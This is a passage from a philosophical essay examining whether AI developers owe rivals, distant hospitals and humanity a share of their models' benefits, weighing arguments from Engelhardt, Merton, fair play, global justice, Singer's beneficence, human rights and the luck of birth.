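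Raz also challenges the usual distinction between harming and failing to help. He argues that people can harm others by denying them what they are due, even if this leaves them no worse off than before, and he uses this to defend taxes that pay for other people's options. If he is right, a developer couldn't defend itself merely by pointing out that the hospitals are no worse off than if its model had never existed. But the argument works only if something is already due to the hospitals, which a libertarian denies.

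### Engelhardt: only permission binds strangers

Taylor and Raz both assume that people can agree that autonomy is worth promoting, but Engelhardt thought that people in a modern society often can't. In *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986), he distinguishes "moral friends", who share enough moral premises or a moral authority to settle their disputes, from "moral strangers", who don't. The distinction isn't about affection, and Cunha, Sanches and Mannes (2024), in *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers*, note that by his account people often marry moral strangers.

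His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Moral strangers disagree about what is good and about which goods matter most.
2. Reason can't settle the disagreement, because any argument for one ranking starts from premises that some of them reject.
3. Force may make people comply, but it can't show that anyone has the moral authority to impose a view.
4. The only source of authority left is the agreement of the people involved.

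For example, two people might disagree about whether liberty matters more than security. They could try to settle this by looking at the consequences, but they would first have to agree on whether losing liberty is a worse consequence than losing security.

Engelhardt calls the resulting rule the principle of permission. People may not do things to others without their consent, and must do for others what they have contracted to do. He also recognises a principle of beneficence, under which people should do good to others. But this principle has almost no content among moral strangers, because they don't agree on what is good. It gains content when someone joins a community with a common view of benefits and harms, or makes an explicit agreement. Engelhardt therefore treats permission as prior to beneficence.

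A developer and a hospital on another continent are probably moral strangers in Engelhardt's sense. He would say that the patients' illnesses are unfortunate but not unfair, since the developer did not cause them, and that without a contract the hospital has no claim to the developer's help. He does allow one general payment, an international tax on land, because he accepts a version of the Lockean proviso and nobody can now leave others as much as they take. Like the left-libertarian charge on raw resources, this tax would cost a developer very little compared with what its model is worth.

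His view gives more support to sharing among companies that have chosen to cooperate. If several developers formed an association whose members agreed to tell each other about dangerous faults, the firm with the safety test would have a duty to share it with a rival who was a fellow member, perhaps even if no written rule mentioned tests. A rival outside the association would have no claim, so on this view the duty depends heavily on what developers have promised.

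*A Transcendental Argument for Agreement as the Sole Sufficient Basis* points out that the principle of permission provides no test for when someone has used force, which casts doubt on whether the principle avoids taking sides. Suppose a health ministry accepts harsh terms for access to a model because patients will die if it refuses. The ministry later says that it had no real choice, and the developer says that it never forced anyone. They now disagree about whether there was a valid agreement, and as moral strangers they have no common standard for deciding. If they also need an agreement about what counts as agreement, either side can block the other by refusing to recognise its consent. Engelhardt's minimal ethic would then become extremely demanding. To avoid this, he would have to add a commitment to resolving conflicts peacefully and an independent account of force, and not everyone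 has to accept either.

The principle also makes it harder to answer Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's question about ownership, because moral strangers never agreed to respect the developer's claim to its model. On ownership, Engelhardt relies on Locke's theory of property, which is at least as controversial as the claim that people should help someone who is dying.

### The people permission leaves exposed

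Cunha and colleagues object that agreements between very unequal people are not neutral. The weaker side may consent to almost anything, and if consent is the only test, the result counts as legitimate. They connect this objection to Engelhardt's opposition to a right to public healthcare and his defence of a market in which poor people sell their organs to richer ones. An AI developer could similarly offer a poor country free readings of medical scans in exchange for permanent control of its patients' records. The country's health ministry might agree only because it had nothing better to offer in return.

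They also discuss "moral vulnerability", their term for the situation of people who suffer because others condemn how they live. Their examples include followers of African-based religions in Brazil, whose places of worship some Christian groups have destroyed, and gay people persecuted on religious grounds. It makes little sense to tell these people to negotiate with groups that don't recognise them as equals. But Engelhardt's principle clearly rules out the violence, since the victims never consented to it. The objection is stronger where there is no violence, as when everyone who could help a group refuses to deal with it.

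People who can't consent are even worse off. Engelhardt admits that general secular morality gives little protection to infants or people with the most severe mental disabilities, because they can't give or refuse permission. A newborn with a heart defect that the developer's model could detect would have no claim on the developer, and hardly any claim on anyone else unless her parents or some community chose to protect her.

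Engelhardt would probably have replied that these consequences are regrettable but do not refute his argument. *A Transcendental Argument for Agreement as the Sole Sufficient Basis* quotes his remark that he had looked for a rational basis for a particular view of the good life and, to his "dismay and sorrow", had found none. He was an Orthodox Christian, and he thought moral communities could require far more of their members than permission does. He also allowed that in some tragic cases the good at stake might be great enough to override respect for permission. He would also have asked his critics where they get their authority. Cunha and colleagues appeal to dignity, human rights and social justice, and a moral stranger may not share their understanding of any of these.

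This reply is persuasive when the dispute is about how people ought to live. A company's directors should not decide which religion's idea of a good death a hospital follows. The reply is much less persuasive when a newborn is sick and someone could easily save her. People from almost every moral tradition agree that her death would be bad, so on this point they are hardly moral strangers. They disagree about how much others must sacrifice to save her and whether anyone may force them to. That disagreement is a reason for caution about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the duty is empty. Engelhardt's failure to find a complete morality that everyone must accept also doesn't rule out justifying a smaller one that includes some duty to help.

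### Joining a community or already belonging to one

Taylor and Engelhardt disagree partly because they care about different parts of autonomy. Taylor sees it as an ability that people develop over many years with a lot of help, so anyone who values it has a reason to value the society that provides that help. Engelhardt cares about a person's authority to grant or refuse permission. Once she can exercise that authority, how she acquired it makes no difference to what she owes. He could therefore accept Taylor's whole account of how autonomy develops in childhood and still deny that it creates a duty.

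The difference would matter if a developer left the association that shares warnings about dangerous faults. Engelhardt would say its duty ends with its membership, except for any commitments meant to last longer. Taylor would say the company's owners can't resign from the commitment that comes with valuing autonomy. As long as they claim a right to run their own affairs because self-direction is so valuable, they have a reason to support the institutions that make other people capable of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* describes a similar but broader view, that people have a strong obligation to support the communities that give their lives meaning.

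Taylor argues more convincingly that people have a reason to support a community than that they have a duty to do so. Valuing autonomy commits people to a community only if they value it impartially, as something worth promoting in everyone. Even then, the commitment is to schools, courts and other institutions that can be supported in many ways, so a company could do its part without sharing any model. Engelhardt's communities can require members to share models, and can specify which test a member must hand over and on what day, but only if the company has agreed to join.

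## Shared knowledge and a shared economy as grounds for a fair return

A company may owe something to a joint undertaking it never agreed to join. Engelhardt would ask what it had promised, but many people think that anyone who takes the results of a common effort should contribute to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this idea to technology and claim that developers owe something in return. Taylor instead gives people a reason to support institutions they value, whether or not they owe anyone anything.

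### The tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the term "global tree of knowledge" for the ideas, theories, data and methods that people have accumulated over millennia. AI models depend on binary arithmetic and logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before anyone could build an electronic computer. No company, however rich, could have produced all of this knowledge alone.

One of their two arguments is about inheritance:

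1. Science is a practice that many generations have kept going for a common purpose, which Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate".
2. It has a norm that people who draw on the common stock of knowledge should also add to it.
3. AI developers draw on this stock heavily.
4. They therefore owe the practice a fair contribution.

The other argument is about people alive now. A modern AI model depends on rare-earth miners, teachers, workers who keep power grids and railways running, taxpayers who fund universities, and the people whose writing becomes training data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that everyone who contributes to a joint effort, even indirectly, should get something back. They quote the philosopher John Broome's view that "weaker claims require some satisfaction". A miner should therefore get something from a model's success, even if she deserves much less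 than an engineer.

Most of the people who built up the inherited stock of knowledge are dead, so a developer can give back to them only by contributing to the work they started. Miners and teachers can be paid directly, so it matters whether they have already been paid enough.

### Merton's norm of sharing

The norm in step 2 comes from the sociology of science. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists expect each other to follow. One is "communism", or common ownership, which later writers usually call communalism. Under this norm, findings belong to the scientific community because they result from collaboration, and a discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem. Boyle's law bears Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could control who used it. Scientists get this recognition only by publishing, so they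 have a selfish reason to share as well as a moral one.

Merton's example of someone who broke the norm is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. Cavendish was probably just modest, and he gained nothing by his secrecy, yet Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's judgment that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". By that standard, the Chamberlens would presumably deserve harsher criticism, because they made a living from their secret.

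But Merton was describing what scientists expect of each other, which doesn't show that they are right to expect it or that anyone outside science has to comply. He also recognised that communalism conflicts with treating technology as private property. He cites an 1897 American court decision, which held that someone who invents something "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." An AI developer could say that it is an inventor in this sense rather than a university.

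That reply is less convincing from a company that acts like a scientific institution when that is useful to it. Some developers send papers to conferences, recruit academics by letting them publish, and point to their own research as evidence that they take safety seriously. Such a company gets the recognition that scientists normally earn by disclosing their findings, which makes it awkward to call secrecy an ordinary business decision. A company that published nothing and wanted no scientific credit would be more consistent, though it might still be taking without giving. Owning an invention also doesn't have to prevent sharing it. Merton mentions scientists who patented their work to make sure the public could use it.

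Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that even when findings are safe to publish, a developer might contribute more by investing its returns in people's education and health. They cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have become important inventors if they had grown up with the means to do so.

Paying for schools may well do more good than publishing another paper, but it doesn't satisfy Merton's norm that scientists share their findings. A scientist who hid her results and gave money to a school would still break it. If developers could always choose the form of their contribution, a company could keep every finding secret and fund scholarships instead.

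### Fair play and unrequested benefits

Step 4 rests on the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 and Rawls later adopted. Hart thought that people who restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to "a similar submission" from anyone who has benefited. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains, a free rider acts wrongly even if he doesn't threaten the scheme. For example, a passenger who rides a train without a ticket breaks the principle even if the train has empty seats and would have run anyway. This matters for science because a developer can use a theorem without leaving less of it for anyone else.

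Nozick replies with a well-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* retells. Some neighbours install a public address system and list all 365 people in the neighbourhood, each of whom has to spend one day playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. After 138 days, your turn comes. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, because otherwise people could put you in their debt by giving you things you hadn't asked for. He similarly denies that people owe present-day society for the language and institutions that long-forgotten people created. If he is right, the argument from inheritance fails.

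Gabriel and Kasirzadeh read Nozick's objection only as a case against enforcement. But Nozick says he will reject both the principle of fairness itself and the idea that people may enforce every obligation owed to them. His objection is therefore broader than they suggest, and they need to answer it even if nobody plans to force developers to share.

Some defenders of fair play answer that the entertainment is too trivial to create an obligation. Others say that hearing music through a window doesn't make anyone a participant. A. John Simmons, who is generally sceptical of duties to obey the state, distinguishes between receiving a benefit and accepting it. He allows that someone can acquire an obligation by accepting benefits that she thinks are worth what they require of her, if she knows that they come from a cooperative scheme.

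### Does using public knowledge for profit create a debt?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the neighbour at the window, go to great trouble to collect public knowledge, train models on it and sell the results. Developers have therefore accepted the benefit by Simmons's standard.

The principle of fair play is easier to apply to AI developers than to citizens. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* describes a problem with using the principle to explain why people must obey the law. The explanation should cover virtually everyone in a country, but many philosophers think that only accepted benefits create obligations, and most citizens never get a real chance to refuse public order or national defence. A duty on AI developers would cover far fewer parties, all of which sought out the knowledge they use.

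But seeking out a benefit and profiting from it don't seem to be enough. Suppose a carpenter learns geometry from a library book and uses it to build expensive staircases. Hardly anyone would say that she owes the world a share of her earnings, even though she could afford to contribute. The people who developed geometry left it for others to use freely, and if someone sent her a bill now, she could fairly compare him to Nozick's neighbours.

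A developer may differ from the carpenter because some of the work it uses was shared on conditions. Some open-source licences, for example, let anyone modify a program but require those who distribute the new version to publish its code too. A company that ignored such a condition would break a special duty, whatever we think of fair play. Most scientific papers come with no such condition.

A more important difference between the developer and the carpenter is that the developer may be withholding the same kind of thing it takes. Hart's principle calls for a *similar* submission. Scientists who follow Merton's norm publish results they could have kept secret. If a company reads all the published methods for testing AI models, uses them to build a better test and then hides it, it benefits from a restraint it refuses to practise.

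This gives the firm with the safety test a fairly strong reason to publish it, since anyone who writes such a test almost certainly builds on published research. If the rival publishes its own safety findings, the firm treats it unfairly by withholding the test. If the rival is equally secretive, it can hardly complain, but the researchers whose work the firm used still can. The same reasoning gives much weaker support to the hospitals that want their scans read. The scientists who published their results did not also run free clinics, so running one would not be the same kind of contribution as theirs.

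Scientists get jobs and prestige for publishing, so someone might object that they give up very little. This objection has some force, since Merton himself thought that scientists' interests and their norms largely coincide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one critic of fair play makes a related point about the law, arguing that people who merely comply with rules may not be cooperating at all. But the researchers' reward comes from their colleagues and universities, and a commercial lab that uses the results and hides its own doesn't help to provide it. Publishing can also be expensive for a researcher who could have sold the method.

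Simmons also doubts that modern states are cooperative enterprises, because they are so large and impersonal. World science as a whole may not be one either, for the same reason. A single research field, in which people read and build on each other's papers, is a much better candidate.

### What wages, taxes and prices have already paid

A developer could say that it has already paid its debt through salaries, taxes, and purchases of goods and services. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that technology companies make these payments, but doubt that the money reaches contributors widely and fairly. They don't estimate the shortfall, which is probably different for each group.

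Engineers and chip makers negotiate their pay, so unless someone cheated or exploited them, the developer owes them nothing more. A miner also gets a wage, but it may be unfairly low because she has no other way to make a living. Her employer is mainly responsible for that, and the companies that buy the same minerals for phones and cars share whatever responsibility AI developers have. The obvious remedy is better pay and safer mines, which would probably help her more than access to a model.

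Taxpayers' claims are harder to assess, because companies don't always pay tax to the countries that educated their staff. A researcher may have studied for free in Romania and then moved to California, where both she and her employer pay taxes, so Romania gets little back for training her. Simmons remarks that people commonly think of public services as something they have bought with their taxes. On that view, Romanian taxpayers have a better case than most for saying that a foreign company got something they had bought.

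People whose writing became training data can most clearly claim that they went unpaid. Most received nothing and could not have known how companies would use their work. But any one person's contribution made almost no difference to the finished model, so the fair price for it might be a fraction of a cent. Members of an online forum have an additional complaint if people stop visiting it because a model trained on it now answers their questions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that developers should not degrade the common stock, and this complaint doesn't depend on fair play.

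Prices may already repay more than all of these. People usually gain more from a new technology than they pay for it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the total gains from their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, developers will repay much of their debt by selling their products. This is probably their best answer, but it works only for people the market reaches. The hospitals that can't afford the model for reading scans get none of its customers' gains.

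Nobody can calculate the exact size of the remaining debt. Suppose a model would be worthless without any one of mathematics, electricity and training data. Its entire value could then be credited to each of the three, and the shares would add up to 300 percent. For ordinary inputs, the market price determines what the developer owes, but public knowledge has no price. A developer may be right that its lead over rivals comes from its own work or money, since they had access to the same public knowledge, but that doesn't mean it created the rest of the model's value.

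Even on a generous estimate, each person would receive very little if the developer paid the return in cash. Suppose a firm makes $10 billion in profit a year, and half of that counts as a return on humanity's common knowledge. Split equally among eight billion people, the $5 billion would come to about 63 cents each. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to "something significant". If that is right, the firm could do more for most people by publishing a useful method or providing a cheap service than by sending them their share.

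### Contributors or everyone?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want their conclusion to cover everyone alive, including fishers, young children and people on remote islands. They concede that not all of them have obviously contributed to AI. They answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so a developer that wants to be sure of repaying everyone it owes should aim to benefit everyone.

This is a sensible way to meet an obligation to people one can't identify. If a bus company found it had overcharged passengers for years but had no record of who they were, it could make amends by lowering its fares. But someone who had never taken the bus would have no complaint if the company repaid its passengers another way. Likewise, the islander can expect to benefit if the developer follows this advice, but that doesn't give her a claim of her own.

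Sometimes a developer can easily identify contributors. If the firm had trained its model on scans from the poor country's hospitals, those hospitals and their patients would have a strong claim to use it. In the example, however, the firm has never dealt with the country, so its hospitals and patients have no such claim.

To cover children, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh return to the argument from inheritance. Investing in children's health and education helps to keep science going. Bacon's idea that science exists to relieve everyone's hardships might also cover a newborn. But participants in a joint effort do not owe its intended beneficiaries in the same way they owe each other. A soup kitchen volunteer who misses his shift treats the other volunteers unfairly, but any claim the hungry people in the queue have on him comes from their hunger. Fair play therefore supports a debt to contributors,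 and extending that debt to everyone requires a further argument.

### Duties from a shared world economy

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from global economic institutions applies regardless of who contributed to a technology. Many philosophers think principles of justice apply to a country's main institutions because those institutions divide the gains from cooperation, back their rules with force and shape people's lives whether they like it or not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now has the same features. Trade is a form of cooperation between people in different countries, treaties and sanctions enforce the rules, and hardly anyone can opt out. For example, prices on the commodity exchange in New York can determine whether a coffee farmer in Ethiopia can keep her children in school, even if she has never heard of the exchange.

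Philosophers who accept this disagree about how much justice requires. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney think the same principles should apply to the world as to a single country, so economic inequality should work to the advantage of the worst off. Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and David Miller defend weaker principles. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy fails even by the weaker standards, noting that 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth. These figures alone don't show that the rules are unjust, since even more people might go hungry without international trade. Specific practices are better evidence. Trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. Whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and keep the money. Multinational companies often escape liability for what they do abroad.

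It is less clear why an AI developer should have to put this right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give three reasons: developers have benefited from the system, they have the power to help, and technology has a large effect on living standards. Only the first depends on the economy being unjust. A company that could easily save a patient would have much the same reason to do so whether she was ill because of injustice or bad luck.

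Developers have plausibly benefited from a shared economy, for example through patents and copyright. Members of the World Trade Organization generally have to enforce foreign companies' intellectual property rights. A poor country's courts might therefore have to stop a local firm from selling hospitals a cheap copy of software they can't otherwise afford. A developer that relied on this rule would be using it to keep help from patients who need it, which goes beyond declining to share a useful product.

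Even so, the most direct remedy for an unjust rule is to change it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention trade reform, tighter regulation of mining and other extractive industries, and redistribution between countries, which are mainly tasks for governments. A developer could help by paying taxes where it does business and not lobbying against fairer patent rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that when governments fail, responsibility can pass to others who are able to help. They also quote the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. If a developer's own products made a country poorer, the developer would have a more specific reason to help that country.

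### Does justice stop at the border?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejects this approach. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argues that people owe each other economic justice only if they live under the same state. Because a state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, it has to justify to each of them the inequalities its laws produce. Nagel thinks international trade bodies don't have this relationship with individuals, because their rules are bargains between governments. On his view, a Californian company and a patient in Kenya owe each other no duties of economic justice.

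But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote Nagel's view that people owe "some minimal concern" to anyone facing starvation or early death from an easily preventable disease. The patients who will die unless somebody reads their scans could therefore still have a claim to help, though not to a fair share of the wealth that AI creates. A schoolteacher in the same country who wants an AI tutor for her pupils would have a much weaker claim under Nagel's view, because her need is less urgent.

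Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on a reply by the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh. He argues that if a powerful global system affects everyone and nobody regulates it justly, that is a reason to start regulating it justly. Otherwise, rich countries could avoid duties of justice by refusing to create the institutions that would give rise to them.

*A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* argues instead that liberals owe duties of justice to everyone, because they believe all people have equal moral worth. People currently carry out these duties within states because states have the stable institutions needed to do so. Citizens may also have a special duty to protect and improve their own institutions, but they still owe justice to people in other states.

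This reply weakens the case that borders matter in themselves. But if people need institutions to treat each other justly, a single company will struggle to do so alone. It would have to guess its fair share, with no tax authority to decide and no assurance that its competitors would pay theirs. The reply therefore supports creating a global fund more than it supports requiring one firm to act as if the fund already existed.

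### Human solidarity

Solidarity is the most direct appeal to membership. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention it as a further argument for their view but do not develop it. They suggest that all people belong to a common enterprise that progresses over time, and so should make sure nobody is involuntarily left behind.

If "common enterprise" means something like science, this is the argument from joint undertaking again, and the islander may still fall outside it. The suggestion is more distinctive if humanity is a community in the way a family is. Associative duties are duties that come with a relationship, such as parenthood or friendship, whether or not the person chose it. Some philosophers think citizens have such duties to each other. Critics answer that the citizens of a large country lack the intimacy and affection that make families and friendships special, while defenders say a relationship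 can be valuable without intimacy or affection.

This idea is harder to extend to all of humanity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people owe associative duties only to those with whom they have a particular relationship. If the community includes every human being, saying that a patient is "one of us" adds little to saying that she is a person, and the duty to help her is an ordinary general duty.

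*A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* proposes a test that leads to a similar result. Someone defending an associative duty should identify a relationship that is valuable in itself and show that it couldn't exist unless people recognised the duty. Friendship passes, since people who felt no duty to help each other in trouble would not be friends. But a company's staff and a distant patient would still be fellow human beings if the company refused to share its model. They may have good reason to care about each other, but their shared humanity doesn't explain what it is.

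### Common ownership of the earth

Common ownership of the earth gives people a more definite claim. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its uncultivated state belongs to everyone, so landowners owe the rest of humanity a rent. He wanted to use the rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. More recently, Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne have defended a global fund that would collect payments for natural resources and share them out.

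Catholic social teaching contains a related principle, the universal destination of goods. It holds that God intended the earth's goods for everyone and that private ownership must respect this purpose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) as part of this tradition. The principle doesn't require equal shares, and people who reject its religious basis would need another reason to accept it.

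If everyone owns the earth, the newborn and the islander have a claim even if they have contributed nothing, and they keep it when they are no longer poor. Common ownership therefore covers everyone, which fair play couldn't do. But it entitles them only to a return on the land, water and minerals that a developer uses. That return would probably be as modest as the charge that left-libertarians favour, and farmers and mining companies might well owe more than AI developers.

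A bolder proposal would treat knowledge as common property too. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw science as part of humanity's common heritage. But in Paine's argument, landowners owe rent because they keep other people off the land. A developer that uses Boole's logic doesn't prevent anyone else from using it, so there is no loss to make up for. A patent does shut other people out. If a company patented a small improvement to an idea everyone already shared, it would owe them something like Paine's rent. It could compensate them by letting them use the improvement.

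## Duties to help that rest on need or unfairness

Arguments from shared knowledge or a shared economy give a newborn on a remote island little or no claim on an AI developer. But if she had a treatable illness that only the developer's model could detect, many people would think her illness was reason enough to help her. Others would add that a child's survival shouldn't depend on where she is born. Neither reason involves the developer's autonomy or any community it belongs to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop these reasons into arguments from beneficence, human rights and the luck of birth.

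### Singer's principle and a weaker one

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. He complained that Britain had given £14.75 million to help them, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the essay, which argues roughly as follows:

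1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter much less, such as clothes they buy only to look well dressed.
4. They therefore ought to give these things up, and do wrong if they don't.

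Singer also offers a weaker version of the second premise, which requires people to prevent only *very* bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both versions require a passer-by to muddy his clothes to save a drowning child. They differ if, for example, a firm could save a thousand patients only by closing a good nursery for its employees' children. The weaker version lets the firm keep the nursery because it matters morally, while the stronger version requires the firm to close it because a thousand lives matter far more.

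Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a different weak principle, that people ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if they can do so with little sacrifice. Developers can often do this by distributing the benefits of their technology widely, so it would be wrong not to.

Singer's principle is about preventing what is bad, but theirs is about producing what is good, so theirs also covers people who are already comfortable and doesn't end once everyone's basic needs are met. This makes it harder to defend. Sinclair observes in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* that chances to make well-off people even better off seem much less likely to create a duty than chances to prevent serious harm. If a stranger is doing fine, I don't normally wrong her by failing to make her a lot richer, even if I could.

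The duty probably extends beyond basic needs. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, imagines someone who could easily pass on information that would reunite another person with a dear friend, but doesn't bother to. That could be wrong, though less wrong than letting that person die. If so, a developer might owe a schoolteacher a useful method that costs nothing to publish, but would be much less likely to owe her an expensive service.

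### The right to science

According to the argument from human rights, people in need have a right to be helped. Others could have a duty to help them even without such a right. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this clause because they thought poor countries needed science in order to develop.

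The same article protects the "moral and material interests" of people who produce scientific, literary or artistic work. Letting creators earn a fair return while everyone else still benefits satisfies both clauses, which conflict only if a creator wants to keep all the benefits.

The Declaration shows what governments were willing to recognise. It doesn't prove that the right exists, and it doesn't specify how large a share each person should get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a narrower argument about basic rights:

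1. Everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, including enough food, healthcare, shelter and education.
2. Some people can't get these things without a particular technology.
3. A right to something includes a claim to the means of getting it. If the need is urgent enough, this claim outweighs an owner's wish for exclusive control.
4. These people therefore have a claim to benefit from the technology.

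Unlike Gewirth's argument, this one starts from the dignity or value of human life, so it isn't meant to convince someone who cares only about himself.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the argument's second premise isn't yet true of most uses of AI. They suggest that a technology need only be the best feasible way of securing a right. People can stay alive without mobile phones, for example, but phones have helped people in poor countries earn a living, get information and reach help in emergencies without waiting decades for better institutions. This weaker condition extends the argument to many more cases, but it also makes each claim easier to rebut, because a health ministry that can look after its patients just as well with more nurses doesn't need the model.

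The argument covers everyone who lacks the essentials of a decent life, but only until they have them. In the example of the medical scans, the patients have a strong claim to a reading, but a family that already has good doctors has no claim under this argument to a second opinion from a machine. If AI makes much better healthcare and education possible, however, people may come to have a right to more than they do now.

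Article 27 has no such limit, since it gives the right to everyone. But a Norwegian who can buy the model at the ordinary price already shares in its benefits, so the right entitles her to little more.

### The luck of birth

The argument from birthplace is about how people fare compared with each other. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also cite the researcher Max Roser, who points out that where the average income is below $1,000 a year, hardly anyone can earn what is normal in a rich country, however hard they work. Their argument runs roughly like this:

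1. Where people are born largely determines their chances in life.
2. Nobody chooses where to be born, and it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.
3. People who have had good luck have a responsibility to help make things fairer.
4. Advanced technology can narrow the gap between countries, and it will probably widen the gap if only rich countries benefit.
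5. Developers therefore ought to help people in poorer countries benefit from it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that this argument applies to everyone. It may give everyone responsibilities, but a dentist in Zurich has no complaint about where she was born, so it doesn't give her a claim to help. It does give one to many people who aren't poor. A nurse in Bulgaria may have all the essentials and still have much worse prospects than an equally good nurse in Switzerland. Her claim lasts until her birthplace no longer holds her back, even if her basic needs are already met.

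Unlike claims about exploitation, the argument doesn't depend on who caused the inequality. This is a strength, but it is also the main difficulty, because a critic can agree that the world is unfair and still deny that a company has to repair something it didn't cause. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that people give fairness a lot of weight in everyday life. They also note that luck plays a large part in invention. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because of a stray Petri dish, so a successful inventor can't attribute everything to her own merit. This weakens her claim to keep all the rewards, but it doesn't show that she owes them to people in another country.

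Fairness also can't explain by itself why anyone should *share*. A firm that sold its model only in rich countries could narrow the gap by withdrawing it from sale. Nobody would gain, and the patients in the poor country would still die. We can explain why this is the wrong remedy only by assuming that helping people matters as well as equality. The duty to share then rests mainly on beneficence, and fairness is more useful for deciding whom to help first. If the firm could afford to serve one more country, fairness would give it a reason to choose the one whose people had the worst start in life.

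A critic might also ask why a developer should share technology rather than send money. Technology has a large effect on living standards, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that governments aren't transferring enough money anyway. They add that people may need certain goods to meet others as equals, as Adam Smith said of linen shirts and leather shoes in eighteenth-century Britain. Access to AI may come to matter in the same way, but for now the patients' country might do more with money.

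### What counts as a little cost?

*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* finds that many moral theories include a duty to help people when the cost isn't too high, but argues that this condition must account for three kinds of cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's phrase "little or minor cost" is similarly unclear.

The cost of sharing an advanced model is what the firm would spend on sharing it, plus any income it would lose. The cost of building the model is high, but it doesn't count here because the firm has already spent that money whether or not it shares. A firm could object that nobody will invest in the next model if its owner has to give it away, and that future patients would suffer as a result. This is a good reason to let developers earn a return, but not much of a reason to refuse people who could never have paid, unless the firm would lose paying customers by giving them free access.

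A more basic disagreement is about whether to measure the helper's sacrifice in absolute terms or against the gain. The philosopher Richard Miller thinks the absolute sacrifice matters. Slater (2021) explains in *Miller's Tale* that Miller's Principle of Sympathy requires people to care about others' needs up to the point where caring more would seriously risk making their own lives worse. Someone who would have to abandon a worthwhile goal she identifies with has reached that limit, however much good she could do by helping more. Miller bases this on equal respect, which he distinguishes from equal concern. A mother can care more about her own child's illness than a stranger's without thinking that the stranger is worth less.

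Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer to weigh the burden of helping against the benefit, and cite Elizabeth Ashford in support. *Contractualism and Poverty Relief* offers some support for this approach from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle always depends on the alternatives, so we have to weigh a firm's complaint about the expense of helping against the patients' complaint about dying.

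A simplified example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much the choice of measure matters. A founder owns a firm that makes $100 million a year, which she spends on a research laboratory that is her life's work. She could spare $5 million a year without giving up anything in the laboratory that she really cares about, so on the absolute measure any cost up to $5 million counts as little. On the relative measure, a cost counts as little if it is at most 5 percent of the gain. To compare costs with gains, the example values each life saved at $1 million.

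| Service (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Yearly gain | Cost as a share of the gain | Little in absolute terms? | Little relative to the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans for one province | $2 million | 100 lives ($100 million) | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Reading scans for the whole country | $60 million | 3,000 lives ($3 billion) | 2% | No | Yes |
| Faster reports for hospitals that already have good doctors | $2 million | $4 million of staff time | 50% | Yes | No |

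On either measure, the founder must serve the province. Serving the whole country would mean giving up much of her laboratory, so she may refuse if the absolute sacrifice matters, but not if only the relative sacrifice does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's principle wouldn't require the faster reports on either measure because, although they take little absolute sacrifice, they achieve nothing extraordinarily good.

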